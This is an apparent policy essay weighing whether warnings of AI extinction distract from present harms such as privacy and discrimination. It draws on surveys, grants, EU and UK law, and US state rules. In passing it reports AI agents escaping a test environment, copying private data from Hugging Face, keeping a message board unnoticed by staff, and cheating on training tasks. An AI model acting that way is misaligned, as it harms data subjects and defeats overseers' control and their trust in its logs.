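| Impact of immediate harm | 2 (1 to 10) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The alarming headlines made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings for those harms should have fallen. The ratings rose in six of the table's seven rows on immediate harm, though usually by too little to rule out chance. In Study 3, people in every group thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally.

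The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in Study 2, which only just misses significance after the adjustment. A natural explanation is that a biased hiring decision may seem less serious to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. But the drop didn't recur in Study 3. Its published figures imply a 95% interval of about −0.2 to +0.4 points, which excludes a fall as large as the one in Study 2. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. However, Study 3 had no British participants, so it didn't test whether the effect would recur among them.

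Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction. That is a fair summary for members of the public who read a few headlines, but the distraction argument is mainly about other people. Gebru, Hanna and Bender worry about regulators and legislators. The experiments didn't test regulators, legislators, editors or funders.

A rating scale also lets participants give both dangers nine out of ten, whereas an editor with one front page or a foundation with one grant has to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank the risks, which is closer to a real choice, but they judge the distraction argument only by the ratings.

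The experiments can't show the effect of long exposure either, because participants saw five headlines once, in early 2024. Someone who has read about rogue agents every week since July 2026 might react differently, either because the subject has crowded out others or because it has made every story about AI more interesting. Hoes and Gilardi also report no separate figure for privacy. The immediate harms they single out are ethical issues, bias, misinformation and job losses.

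### Searches, grants and alliances

There are no experiments on institutions, so Swoboda and colleagues rely on indicators that Grunewald compiled in 2023. Grunewald works on AI governance and places himself closer to the people who worry about extinction. He looked at policy, Google searches, social media followers and grants, and thought that together they gave some reason to believe that talk of extinction had not reduced attention to present harms.

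In the most ambitious part of his study, he estimated how searches for 14 topics and people changed when searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of their usual variation), allowing for general interest in AI. Ten of the 14 estimates were indistinguishable from zero. Among the other four, searches for Bender rose by 0.4 standard deviations and those for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3, while searches for copyright fell by 0.3 and those for "AI ethics" by 0.1.

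Grunewald mentions copyright as a possible exception to his conclusion, but the small fall in searches for "AI ethics" also counts against the conclusion. All these estimates assume that nothing else affected both kinds of search, but a big news story about OpenAI could easily have done so. He also admits that the model is inaccurate.

In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $0.57 million for five years. In August 2023, after the burst of publicity about extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million for three years, nearly four times as much per year. Its grants to the Distributed AI Research Institute went from $1 million for three years to $1.1 million for two. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, without giving a timeline.

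These grants make it unlikely that money for present harms disappeared. But foundations may take months to decide on a grant, so some of these decisions could predate the publicity. Grunewald also gives no matching figures for groups that work on existential risk, so we can't tell from his figures what share of the money each field receives. The share for present harms could shrink even if the amount grew every year.

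Domínguez Hernández and co-authors describe a visibility gap in which discussions of AI governance give speculative catastrophes more prominence than documented harms. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, contrast this with Hoes and Gilardi's result and leave the effect on institutions open. The two findings are compatible, because voters could care about biased software as much as ever while officials planning a summit put extinction at the top of the agenda.

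The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of extinction claims, no longer thinks they distract from present harms. When Hoes and Gilardi's article came out in April 2025, he praised it and wrote that he "was wrong about the distraction argument", adding that he had changed his view more than a year earlier. He thinks neither individuals nor the coalitions that lobby for policy have been distracted. Since Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, he wrote, the people who work on AI safety and those who work on AI ethics have often benefited from each other, although they are generally unwilling to work together.

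Narayanan still rejects most claims about superintelligence, so he had no obvious reason to make this concession. But it is an informed judgement about American politics, not a measurement, and he made it before extinction became front-page news again in 2026.

Talk of extinction could also make present dangers less credible, even if it takes no attention from them. Nicholas Carlini, who led the experiment that extracted personal details from GPT-2, describes this problem in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (2025), an essay he wrote between jobs at Google and Anthropic. He says the argument for doom sounds so much like science fiction that many reasonable researchers he talks to also dismiss more ordinary dangers, some of which are already here, such as software that influences parole and health care decisions. If he is right, more news coverage wouldn't fix the loss of credibility and could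 even make it worse. However, his evidence is private conversations, and nobody has measured how common the reaction is.

### Do present harms crowd out extinction?

Some people who fear extinction make the opposite complaint. Some say "safety" has become so closely associated with campaigns against bias that the Trump administration no longer wants to hear the word, even when the speaker means loss of control. Others think work on present harms takes money and talent from the larger problem. Hoes and Gilardi's article doesn't settle this, because it reports how existential headlines affect concern about immediate harms but not the reverse.

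Extinction is harder to campaign on than present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four of the 18 messages.

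Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. They did a little better among people aged 18 to 24, where they came fourth out of six. Trippenbach and colleagues think this is because reminders of death make people defensive and an AI takeover is unlike anything people have experienced, but say they haven't tested these explanations for AI.

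Unlike Hoes and Gilardi's ratings, this method forces people to choose between messages. But it measures which message people prefer, so it can't show that hearing about jobs makes anyone care less about extinction. Three messages per theme is also a small sample of what a campaign could say. Trippenbach and colleagues work for campaign and policy organisations and want the public to press for AI regulation. They take the risk of extinction seriously, but their result implies that the danger they fear most is a poor one for a campaign to lead with.

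These results offer little reassurance to people who campaign about privacy or discrimination. Privacy was not among the six themes. The closest theme to discrimination was inequality, and participants often picked its messages as the least persuasive. The most persuasive themes were jobs and children, so a campaigner against biased hiring software may be competing for attention with those issues more than with extinction.

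Other surveys suggest that people take existential risk seriously without thinking it likely. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 400 American voters and 120 AI experts about 18 risks. Both groups thought existential risks much less likely than economic and ethical ones, which include privacy risks, but more damaging if they occurred. Voters thought existential risks more likely than experts did. The experts may not be typical of their field, since only 120 of the 8,000 contacted took part.

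Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls from 2023 and 2025 in which around 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI. But Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the pause letter and the Statement, and searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. If the public paid so little attention to extinction, the subject can't have drawn much attention away from others. These figures all predate September 2026, when Jacob Coxon's resignation brought extinction back into the headlines.

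### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

In 2026 critics linked the distraction argument to AI companies' commercial interests. Stan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that within one fortnight in June, OpenAI and Anthropic both published papers calling for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed for stock market listings.

The essayist Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who warn of extinction are really saying their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. He thinks this fantasy distracts from the damage AI is already doing. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, makes the milder claim that such warnings can double as a sales pitch, which leaves open whether the people who give them are sincere.

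In April, The Straits Times column *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* set out the history behind the charge that warnings about AI serve as marketing. In 2019 OpenAI withheld GPT-2 because it was supposedly too dangerous. It later released the model, and the only result was more curiosity about what OpenAI was building. The columnist sees the same pattern in Anthropic's decision to let only selected companies use Mythos. Research since the 1940s has found that an argument can be more persuasive if the speaker admits its weaknesses, so frankness about danger could help sell a product.

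The comparison with GPT-2 has become less convincing. Carlini went to a dinner that OpenAI held in 2019 to discuss the model, intending to argue that the company's caution was unreasonable. He still says that GPT-2 did no damage, but he now thinks the people who worried about its successors were right. Three months after the column appeared, Anthropic disclosed its models' first break-ins.

Journalists at TechCrunch debated the charge in September, according to *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site ifeng. Kirsten Korosec suggested that when companies disclose how their models got around restrictions, they may be showing off without meaning to, since nobody would fear losing control of a weak model. She thought many of the researchers and executives were sincere, but that their warnings still suited the companies' commercial interests. Sean O'Kane replied that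 the recent incidents suggested to him that the companies don't fully understand how their models behave, and didn't look like polished publicity. Anthony Ha thought Coxon deserved more credit than the executives because he had lost his job over his opinion.

Some of the companies' actions since the summer are hard to explain as advertising. OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, and California is suing the company over its agents. Before these events, Swoboda and colleagues argued that companies would take a risk by using existential warnings as a deliberate distraction, because alarmed voters and politicians are likely to demand more regulation now. Critics such as Yann LeCun answer that Anthropic wants regulation, as long as it hurts competitors more.

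Nobody in this exchange offers evidence that the warnings raise a company's value. Investors may instead be paying for better models and fast-growing revenue. If the companies' shares trade publicly, economists could compare price changes after warnings with those after product launches, though this won't be easy if companies do both in the same fortnight. A prospectus would also be informative, because companies use it to tell investors what could go badly wrong. O'Kane joked that Anthropic's lawyers might now have to explain that human extinction would be bad for business.

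Some of the critics also have products to sell. Karolis Kaciulis, an engineer at Surfshark, which sells privacy software, says in TechRadar's *Stop worrying about an AI apocalypse* that the debate is "clearly a marketing move" and a distraction from deepfake fraud and the loss of privacy. He also suggests that language models may have stopped improving, but METR's measurements suggest that they are still improving.

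Even a warning that helps to sell shares doesn't necessarily take attention from the victims of present harms. Ha thinks talk of extinction can easily take up all the attention, so that people overlook problems such as lost jobs, the energy that data centres use and its effect on the climate. He doesn't mention privacy or discrimination.

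## How have lawmakers and regulators divided their attention?

In 2023 two politicians asked for more attention to present harms. Margrethe Vestager, who ran digital policy at the European Commission, told the BBC in June that discrimination was a more pressing danger than extinction, whose likelihood she called "quite small". On 1 November Kamala Harris, then US vice president, spoke in London about an old man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm. "Is that not existential for him?" she asked. In the same speech she also called AI-made bioweapons a profound threat.

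Laws, budgets and staffing are better evidence of governments' priorities than speeches, which are easy to make. If fear of catastrophe displaced work on present harms, there should be cases where governments dropped or delayed protections of privacy or equal treatment to focus on catastrophic risks. Several governments did weaken such protections between 2024 and 2026, but mostly for other reasons, chiefly the cost to business. The two most likely cases of displacement are a list of risks in a European code of practice and the remit of a British research institute.

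### The two tracks of the EU's AI Act

In 2021, the European Commission proposed an AI Act that would regulate AI according to its use. The act would ban a few practices and set strict rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that ranks job applicants. The proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and underlie products such as ChatGPT. Lawmakers added such rules during the negotiations because these models had attracted so much attention, according to Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025).

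The strictest of the added rules apply to models with systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models and has a significant impact on the European market. The impact can come from a model's reach or from its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

| | High-risk uses | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
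| --- | --- | --- |
| What brings a system under the rules | Its use in a listed field, such as hiring, education, credit or law enforcement, or as a safety component in certain products | The model's capabilities or an equivalent impact |
| Main duties | Manage risks, check data for bias, keep records, allow human oversight | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
| Main supervisors | National authorities | The Commission's AI Office |
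| Dates | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products | Duties since August 2025. Enforcement since August 2026 for new models, and from August 2027 for older ones |

EU lawmakers kept the AI Act's high-risk rules when they added rules for powerful models, so the additions made the law longer without reducing protection against discrimination. But the argument over these models dominated the last weeks of negotiation in late 2023 and for a while threatened the whole law.

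The rules on hiring, credit and similar uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and Parliament approved it in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). The preamble to the amending law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the reasons. The technical standards for compliance weren't ready, and member states were late in setting up their supervisory authorities. Lawmakers thought keeping the date would raise companies' costs too much. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the Parliament's research service, also describes the delays to the standards and authorities.

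None of these reasons concerns catastrophic risk. Yet the rules for general-purpose models became enforceable on schedule, even though companies had pressed in 2025 for a two-year pause. Mostly different people did the preparatory work for the two tracks, which makes it less likely that the EU neglected one to finish the other. The other track required standards bodies to write standards and 27 governments to appoint authorities. For general-purpose models, 13 independent experts wrote the code of practice, and a single office in Brussels enforces the rules. This simpler task explains much of the difference, though the Commission may also have pushed harder for the code.

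The delay will last far beyond 2027 for some tools. If a type of system is already on sale when the high-risk rules start to apply, its maker can keep selling it without meeting those rules until the design changes significantly. A company could launch a recruitment tool in November 2027 and sell it unchanged for years. Under the original timetable, only tools launched before August 2026 would have had this exemption.

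The same amending law strengthens other protections. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems intended to make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It also bans systems that foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material because their provider has not taken reasonable precautions. The law also lets more companies use sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, to find and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary. This should help auditors, who often don't know which group an applicant belongs to.

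Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. He said in May that he "cannot be happy" about the delay but that some changes, such as the ban on sexual images, were necessary (Schröter (2026), in *AI, the European Data Protection Supervisor*). The bargain suggests that present harms also compete with one another for attention. Millions of sexualised images on a social network had caused a scandal a few months earlier, while almost nobody can see a biased score on a CV.

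### Fundamental rights in the code of practice

The code of practice is a voluntary guide that shows developers of general-purpose models how to comply with the Act. Experts drafted it between September 2024 and July 2025, and the place of fundamental rights was among the most disputed points. The second draft separated "systemic risks", such as loss of oversight, from "additional risks for consideration", which included fundamental rights. Critics objected to the hierarchy. The third draft, in March 2025, still left risks to fundamental rights in an optional appendix, together with child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out that the Act itself gives discrimination and harm to privacy as examples of the risks at stake. (CDT is the Centre for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights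 group.)

Sixteen organisations and individuals protested in an open letter, CDT's *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025), which answers three arguments for the draft.

The drafters wanted to make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. According to the letter, all but one of these frameworks make no serious attempt to cover human rights or child abuse material, and Meta's and Google's leave out bias and discrimination. If so, the companies' choice of which dangers to cover shaped the public rules. This is better evidence for the distraction argument than anything executives have said in interviews.

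A second argument was that rights are more clearly at risk when someone builds a product on a model than when a developer trains the model. This is partly right, because an employer's instructions and even the order of the CVs can change which applicant a model prefers. But Bone and colleagues traced most of the age bias in one family of models to the developer's own training, which an employer can't undo. The argument also relied on the companies that build products to deal with discrimination. The later delay weakened it, because those companies' new duties under the Act now start in December 2027 at the earliest.

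The third argument was that ordinary bias didn't legally qualify as a systemic risk, because the drafters thought such a risk had to be specific to high-impact capabilities. The letter answers that the definition names fundamental rights and that a model's reach can make a risk systemic. The Act's text offers support for both positions. Small open models also discriminate, so bias is hardly specific to the most capable ones, but a biased model that thousands of employers use can shut out far more people. Members of the European Parliament and a representative of the Spanish presidency, who had negotiated the Act, supported the critics.

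The final code partly met the objections. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, and the code mentions discrimination, privacy and sexual images as examples to consider. A developer must therefore assess the risk of biological weapons, but it can decide that biased CV scores are not a systemic risk of its model and not assess them further.

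Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the EU's AI Act, told the IAPP that legislators had secured important provisions on fundamental rights. The human rights group WITNESS called the final version more balanced but still thought it favoured companies' interests over civil society's requests.

The code did give catastrophic risks more prominence than present harms. The protest letter's signatories suspected a commercial cause, that the drafters were pressed to shorten the code so more companies would sign it. Concern about catastrophe and commercial pressure can both explain the result, since companies wanted a short list and the risks that survived were largely those they had already agreed to assess. Concern about catastrophe didn't divide the critics. The signatories included The Future Society, which also works on large-scale dangers from advanced AI.

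### Loosening data protection law

The EU is also rewriting parts of the GDPR. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, agreed on its position on a second simplification proposal. According to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, the privacy group noyb objects most to a new article on AI, which it reads as presuming that a company has an overriding legitimate interest in using personal data to train or run AI.

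This would change the last step of the current test, which weighs people's rights against the company's interest. If noyb is right, the presumption would favour the company from the start, and the people whose data it uses would have to object. The Council's text mentions their right to object, but critics say this adds no protection because people already have that right.

Society for Computers and Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* says the Council keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds a provision on pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces a person's name. But critics say this provision would regularly put user IDs and IP addresses outside the GDPR. The effect would depend on how easily a company must be able to identify someone before the GDPR applies.

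Governments justify the proposal as simplification. Ireland's trade minister, Helen McEntee, said it would maintain "high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights", as quoted in The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. That claim is hard to check because, according to noyb, the Commission chose a fast procedure and did not assess the effect on fundamental rights. Fear of catastrophe is an unlikely motive for the proposal, because easier access to training data helps companies build more powerful models.

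The change is not yet law. Negotiations can begin only after the European Parliament adopts its own position, which it had not done by late November, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

### What the data protection authorities say

Data protection authorities stayed focused on privacy when the risk of extinction made headlines. In June 2023, three weeks after the Statement on AI Risk, the G7 countries' authorities published a joint statement on generative AI. They reminded developers that existing privacy law already applied, and covered topics such as the legal basis for collecting data, security, and people's right to have their data corrected or erased. The Garante's case against OpenAI, which was already under way, relied on the same law.

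Stephen Almond, director for regulatory risk at Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), promised in the ICO's *Don't be blind to AI risks in rush to see opportunity* (2023) to check whether businesses had dealt with privacy risks before introducing generative AI. He thought the risks depended on the setting, since a chatbot for a cinema raises different questions from one for a sexual health clinic. In February 2024 John Edwards, the Information Commissioner, saw no need for special AI regulation at that stage and expected AI to become part of every regulator's work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Vows to Safeguard Privacy in AI Era*.

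The ICO soon tested this approach. In October 2023 it issued Snap a preliminary enforcement notice over Snapchat's chatbot, because the company might not have properly assessed the risks to its users. Snap then did a more thorough assessment, and the ICO closed the case in 2024 without a penalty. In *Regulators urged to get proactive on generative AI* (Mason, 2023), an article produced with the British consulate in Melbourne, Almond had admitted that existing law has gaps. He wanted to fill them with targeted laws rather than "one giant regime".

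A regulator that can use existing law doesn't have to wait for legislators, so competing demands on their time affect it less, though it still needs staff to investigate. The view that existing law suffices is also more convincing for a chatbot launched without a risk assessment than for a model from which someone's address can't be reliably removed.

In May 2024 a leading privacy conference added ".ai" to its name, and Wiewiórowski used his closing speech there to ask whether data protection was becoming a branch of AI policy. He warned in *Devising a trajectory towards a just and fair future* (2024) that confusing data protection with the "AI hype" could mean the end of a fundamental right. He described the AI Act as a law about selling products, with no serious answers on how to protect rights, and noted that its supervisors need not be independent in the way data protection authorities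 must be.

Wiewiórowski's complaint is about AI in general, not extinction. A privacy regulator could lose influence even to an AI office that works only on biased hiring software. But the AI Act has also given privacy regulators some new power. Wiewiórowski's office now supervises AI in the EU's institutions and has set up an AI unit, and national bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain companies' documents through the authorities that supervise AI. How much independence these regulators keep will depend on whether they get new staff for the new work.

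### Britain's renamed institute

The United Kingdom founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, says the institute will focus on the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

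Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said the focus had been on security from the start. But the previous government said at the launch that the institute would explore all the risks, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to a complete loss of control. So the stated remit narrowed, even if few of the scientists had to change their work. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes a critic at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. The fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change disappointing, according to UKTN (2025).

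Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee that his department was dealing with bias through other programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge. That competition offered up to £400,000 when it opened in 2023, while the taskforce that became the Safety Institute had started with £100 million. The gap shows that the government thought AI safety worth more research money, but not that either programme lost money to the other. The comparison also leaves out the ICO, which funds its data protection work mainly through fees from organisations that handle personal data, and a larger budget for the institute doesn't reduce those fees.

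The government didn't emphasize extinction in its case for the new name either. In his letter, Kyle mentions the possibility that models themselves could become dangerous, but he writes mostly about criminals and national security. Fortune (2025) discussed the change alongside the American government's turn against caution on AI that same week. The new remit also includes sexual images of children, which are a present harm. It separates crime and security from fairness, rather than following the usual division between future and present dangers.

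Britain has been slow to legislate on both catastrophic risks and present harms. In July 2024 the government promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models. Parliament had passed no such law by September 2026, when its Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The institute that works on catastrophic risks is well funded but has no statutory basis. Privacy complaints are covered by an existing statute, which is enforced by a regulator with many other duties.

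### American states and the federal government

California is the best American case for comparison because it has acted on both kinds of harm. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of very expensive models to take precautions against mass casualties and other extreme damage. One of his objections was that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used for critical decisions or with sensitive data. His reasoning supports regulating AI by its use, as the EU does in its rules for high-risk systems.

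A year later, on 29 September 2025, he signed SB 53. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Two days later, new state rules on employment discrimination by automated systems took effect. They confirm that existing civil rights law covers such systems and require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. The legislature passed SB 53, while a civil rights agency wrote the employment rules, so work on one did not have to delay the other.

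New York has a similar division of labour. The state's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and takes effect in January 2027, puts safety and reporting duties on developers of the most advanced models. New York City has required audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. The weaknesses in those audits, such as the pooled figures that vendors may use, come from the way the city wrote its rules two years before the state passed its law on catastrophic risk.

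In May 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a broad law against discrimination by AI in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Companies complained about the cost, and in August 2025 legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. Colorado had no law on catastrophic risk that could have drawn their attention away, so a law against AI discrimination can evidently be delayed even when fear of extinction plays no part.

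Federal attention to both subjects has depended on who was president. Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests and directed agencies to act against discrimination by algorithms. Donald Trump revoked the whole order on his first day in office in January 2025. His action plan of that July still called for testing advanced models for national security risks, including biological weapons. It also directed the government's standards agency to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risk.

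Work against discrimination thus lost more than work on dangerous capabilities, but mainly because the administration was hostile to anti-discrimination work. That hostility extends well beyond AI, as Trump's earlier order on disparate impact shows. In December 2025, he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and singled out Colorado's, saying it might force models to produce false results. He didn't argue that officials should work on the risk of extinction instead.

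### From Bletchley to New Delhi

International summits have addressed catastrophic risk alongside other subjects. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The declaration also listed bias and privacy among the problems to address, but the meeting was mainly about advanced models and their dangers. In Seoul the following May, governments adopted innovation and inclusivity as goals alongside safety, and 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks.

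The emphasis changed at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Vice President JD Vance told delegates that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, supports the move away from existential risk. It argues that policymakers and researchers should spend most of their limited resources on more urgent harms.

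That argument relies partly on a forecast that has held up poorly. In July 2025 the commentary said there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician, but METR has since attributed most of an acceleration in Anthropic's progress to AI. (Brookings discloses that Meta is one of its donors and says donations don't influence its findings.) The commentary also doesn't name a privacy or discrimination programme that would receive the resources it proposes freeing.

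As extinction moved down the agenda of the international AI summits, economic growth gained at least as much attention as the victims of present harms did. At the Paris summit, the French government announced €109 billion of private investment in AI. The summit's declaration referred to ethical and inclusive AI, but the United States and Britain refused to sign it. India hosted the next meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026, and gave most prominence to economic development and wider access to the technology.

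The summits are therefore evidence that more attention to existential risk doesn't have to mean less attention to present harms, or vice versa. They are weak evidence about how well people are protected, because none of the declarations is binding, and a country that leaves bias out of a communiqué can still prosecute an employer for discrimination.

### Where real competition would appear

The best evidence on whether existential risk and present harms compete for governments' attention would be a decision in which a government had to choose between them and recorded why. Counting laws wouldn't settle the question, because enforcement staffing may vary widely from one law to another, and a single rule on general-purpose models can cover both loss of control and privacy.

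The EU's AI Office could soon face such choices. It already supervises general-purpose models, and the 2026 amendments widen its powers over AI products that a company builds on its own models and over AI in very large online platforms and search engines. Staff who assess whether a model could help make a biological weapon may work beside colleagues who investigate sexual images on a social network. In the preamble, lawmakers ask the Commission to give the office enough money and permanent experts, but they leave the amounts to the normal budget procedure. If the office moved investigators from discrimination cases to loss-of-control risks without replacing them, work on existential threats would displace work on present harms.

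National authorities can ask the office to act on the systems it supervises, and it must tell them within four months whether it will, with reasons if it won't. Researchers could compare these replies by type of harm. Refusals for lack of staff would help show how the office sets priorities, especially if it accepted requests about dangerous capabilities in the same months. The comparison can't cover biased hiring tools until the high-risk rules apply in December 2027.

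In Britain, one department funds both the Security Institute and the fairness programmes, so its yearly accounts could show whether one grows at the other's expense. The accounts would have to show where any money cut from the fairness programmes went, since the department might be cutting everything or might have lost interest in bias for political reasons.

Legislative time is harder to trace, because parliaments rarely record which bill they set aside to debate another. A British AI bill would provide a test if ministers proposed to cover both catastrophic risk and discrimination and then ran short of time. The drafts and committee minutes would show which clauses ministers dropped first, and whether they did so to save the rest of the bill or because companies had objected.

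## Do measures against one kind of harm help or hinder the other?

Even a government with enough time and staff to address both kinds of harm could find that a remedy for one makes the other worse. If a company reads its users' conversations to find someone who is planning a biological attack, it also reads what other people have told the chatbot about their illnesses and marriages. Other remedies, such as independent audits, can help with both, though less than one might hope.

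### Audits and records of training data

Auditors of every kind need much the same access: the model, its training data, the logs of its use and the freedom to publish what they find. But they look for different things. Four Canadian privacy commissioners reported on ChatGPT in May 2026, in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *PIPEDA Findings #2026-002*. According to Mondaq's *Actionable Privacy Practice Takeaways From The Joint Investigation Of OpenAI*, the commissioners examined whether OpenAI had an appropriate purpose and valid consent, how open it was, how accurate its outputs were, whether people could see, correct and delete their data, how long it kept the data, and who was accountable. They found that OpenAI had collected too much data, including details about people's health and political views.

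To test hiring software for bias, an auditor would compare the success rates of different groups, such as older and younger applicants. To test for loss of control, an auditor would give an agent a hard task in a closed environment, see whether it tries to get out, and check whether its logs match what it did. A system may pass either test and fail the other. For example, a model that gives matched CVs identical scores may still break out of its test environment.

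The Canadian investigation began in April 2023 and took three years. By the time it ended, OpenAI had retired the models it covered. The commissioners still obtained changes that should help with later models, such as a tool that masks names and phone numbers in public datasets, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI violated Canadian privacy laws, federal and provincial watchdogs say*. An audit for loss of control, however, has to finish before a company gives an agent wide access, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face needed only days to do it.

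Records of training data can also help several kinds of auditor. A privacy auditor can check whether a developer copied a forum where people discuss their illnesses, and a safety researcher can check whether the data included papers on dangerous viruses. But a list of websites doesn't cover the later training, in which developers reward the model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI traced some of its agents' cheating to a task of that kind, so an auditor who worries about loss of control also needs records of the tasks and rewards.

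Keeping records can conflict with deleting data, since an old dataset is useful evidence but still contains people's details. The Canadian commissioners dealt with this by letting OpenAI keep retired datasets as historical references. The paNOW article *OpenAI did not respect Canadian privacy laws in developing ChatGPT, probe finds* (2026) reports that OpenAI must confirm that strong protections keep these datasets out of the development of new models.

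### Incident reports, whistleblowers and lawsuits

When OpenAI's agents copied private data from Hugging Face, this was both a data breach and an escape from a test. A privacy regulator would ask whose data the agents took and whether anyone had told those people. Someone investigating loss of control would ask how the agents got out, what the staff had noticed and how quickly the staff could have stopped them.

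The overlap doesn't extend to near misses. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) writes that a team at OpenAI noticed the agents' message board as early as May but didn't understand its significance. When the agents' activity crashed the service, OpenAI rebuilt it, wiping the board. If no personal data had leaked by then, a data breach law wouldn't have required a report. A duty to report near misses might have brought in outsiders two months before the attack, though they too could have missed the board's significance.

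For discrimination, which rarely shows in a single decision, regular statistics on how different groups fare would be more useful than incident reports.

Whistleblowers need protection from dismissal whichever harm they report, and a court would ask similar questions about whether their belief was reasonable and whether the company punished them. But an engineer who reports that a hiring model marks down older people can point to a law that the company may be breaking. A colleague who thinks the next model could escape may have no such law, so a statute that protects only reports of illegal conduct would leave that colleague exposed. A statute limited to catastrophic risk would leave the engineer exposed instead, and neither statute helps if nobody inside the company has measured the problem.

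Liability gives companies a financial reason to take care before anyone gets hurt. In a discrimination case, the court compares how the software treats different groups. If someone used a chatbot to carry out an attack, the court would ask whether the company could have foreseen the attack, whether it took reasonable precautions and whether the attack would have happened anyway. The incentive is weaker for harms that victims never discover and for the very largest harms. A company that would go bankrupt after a disaster with 10,000 deaths has no additional financial reason to prevent one with 10 million, and nobody could sue after extinction.

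### Searching private conversations for dangerous ones

Suppose a company scans 100 million conversations, of which 1,000 (1 in 100,000) are dangerous. Its filter catches 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 990 | 99,999 | 100,989 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 99,899,001 | 99,899,011 |

Only 990 of the 100,989 flags are correct, or about 1%. The filter makes few mistakes, but dangerous conversations are so rare that the mistakes far outnumber them. For half the flags to be correct, the filter would have to limit false alarms to about 1 in 100,000 harmless conversations. That would be difficult because, as OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) acknowledges, people also write about violence in fiction, history and politics.

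If a second, more careful model rereads only the flagged conversations, keeps 95% of the dangerous ones and clears 99% of the others, about 940 dangerous and 1,000 harmless conversations remain. Human reviewers then have fewer than 2,000 to read instead of more than 100,000. This helps less if both models make the same mistakes, such as flagging a novelist's realistic bomb plot.

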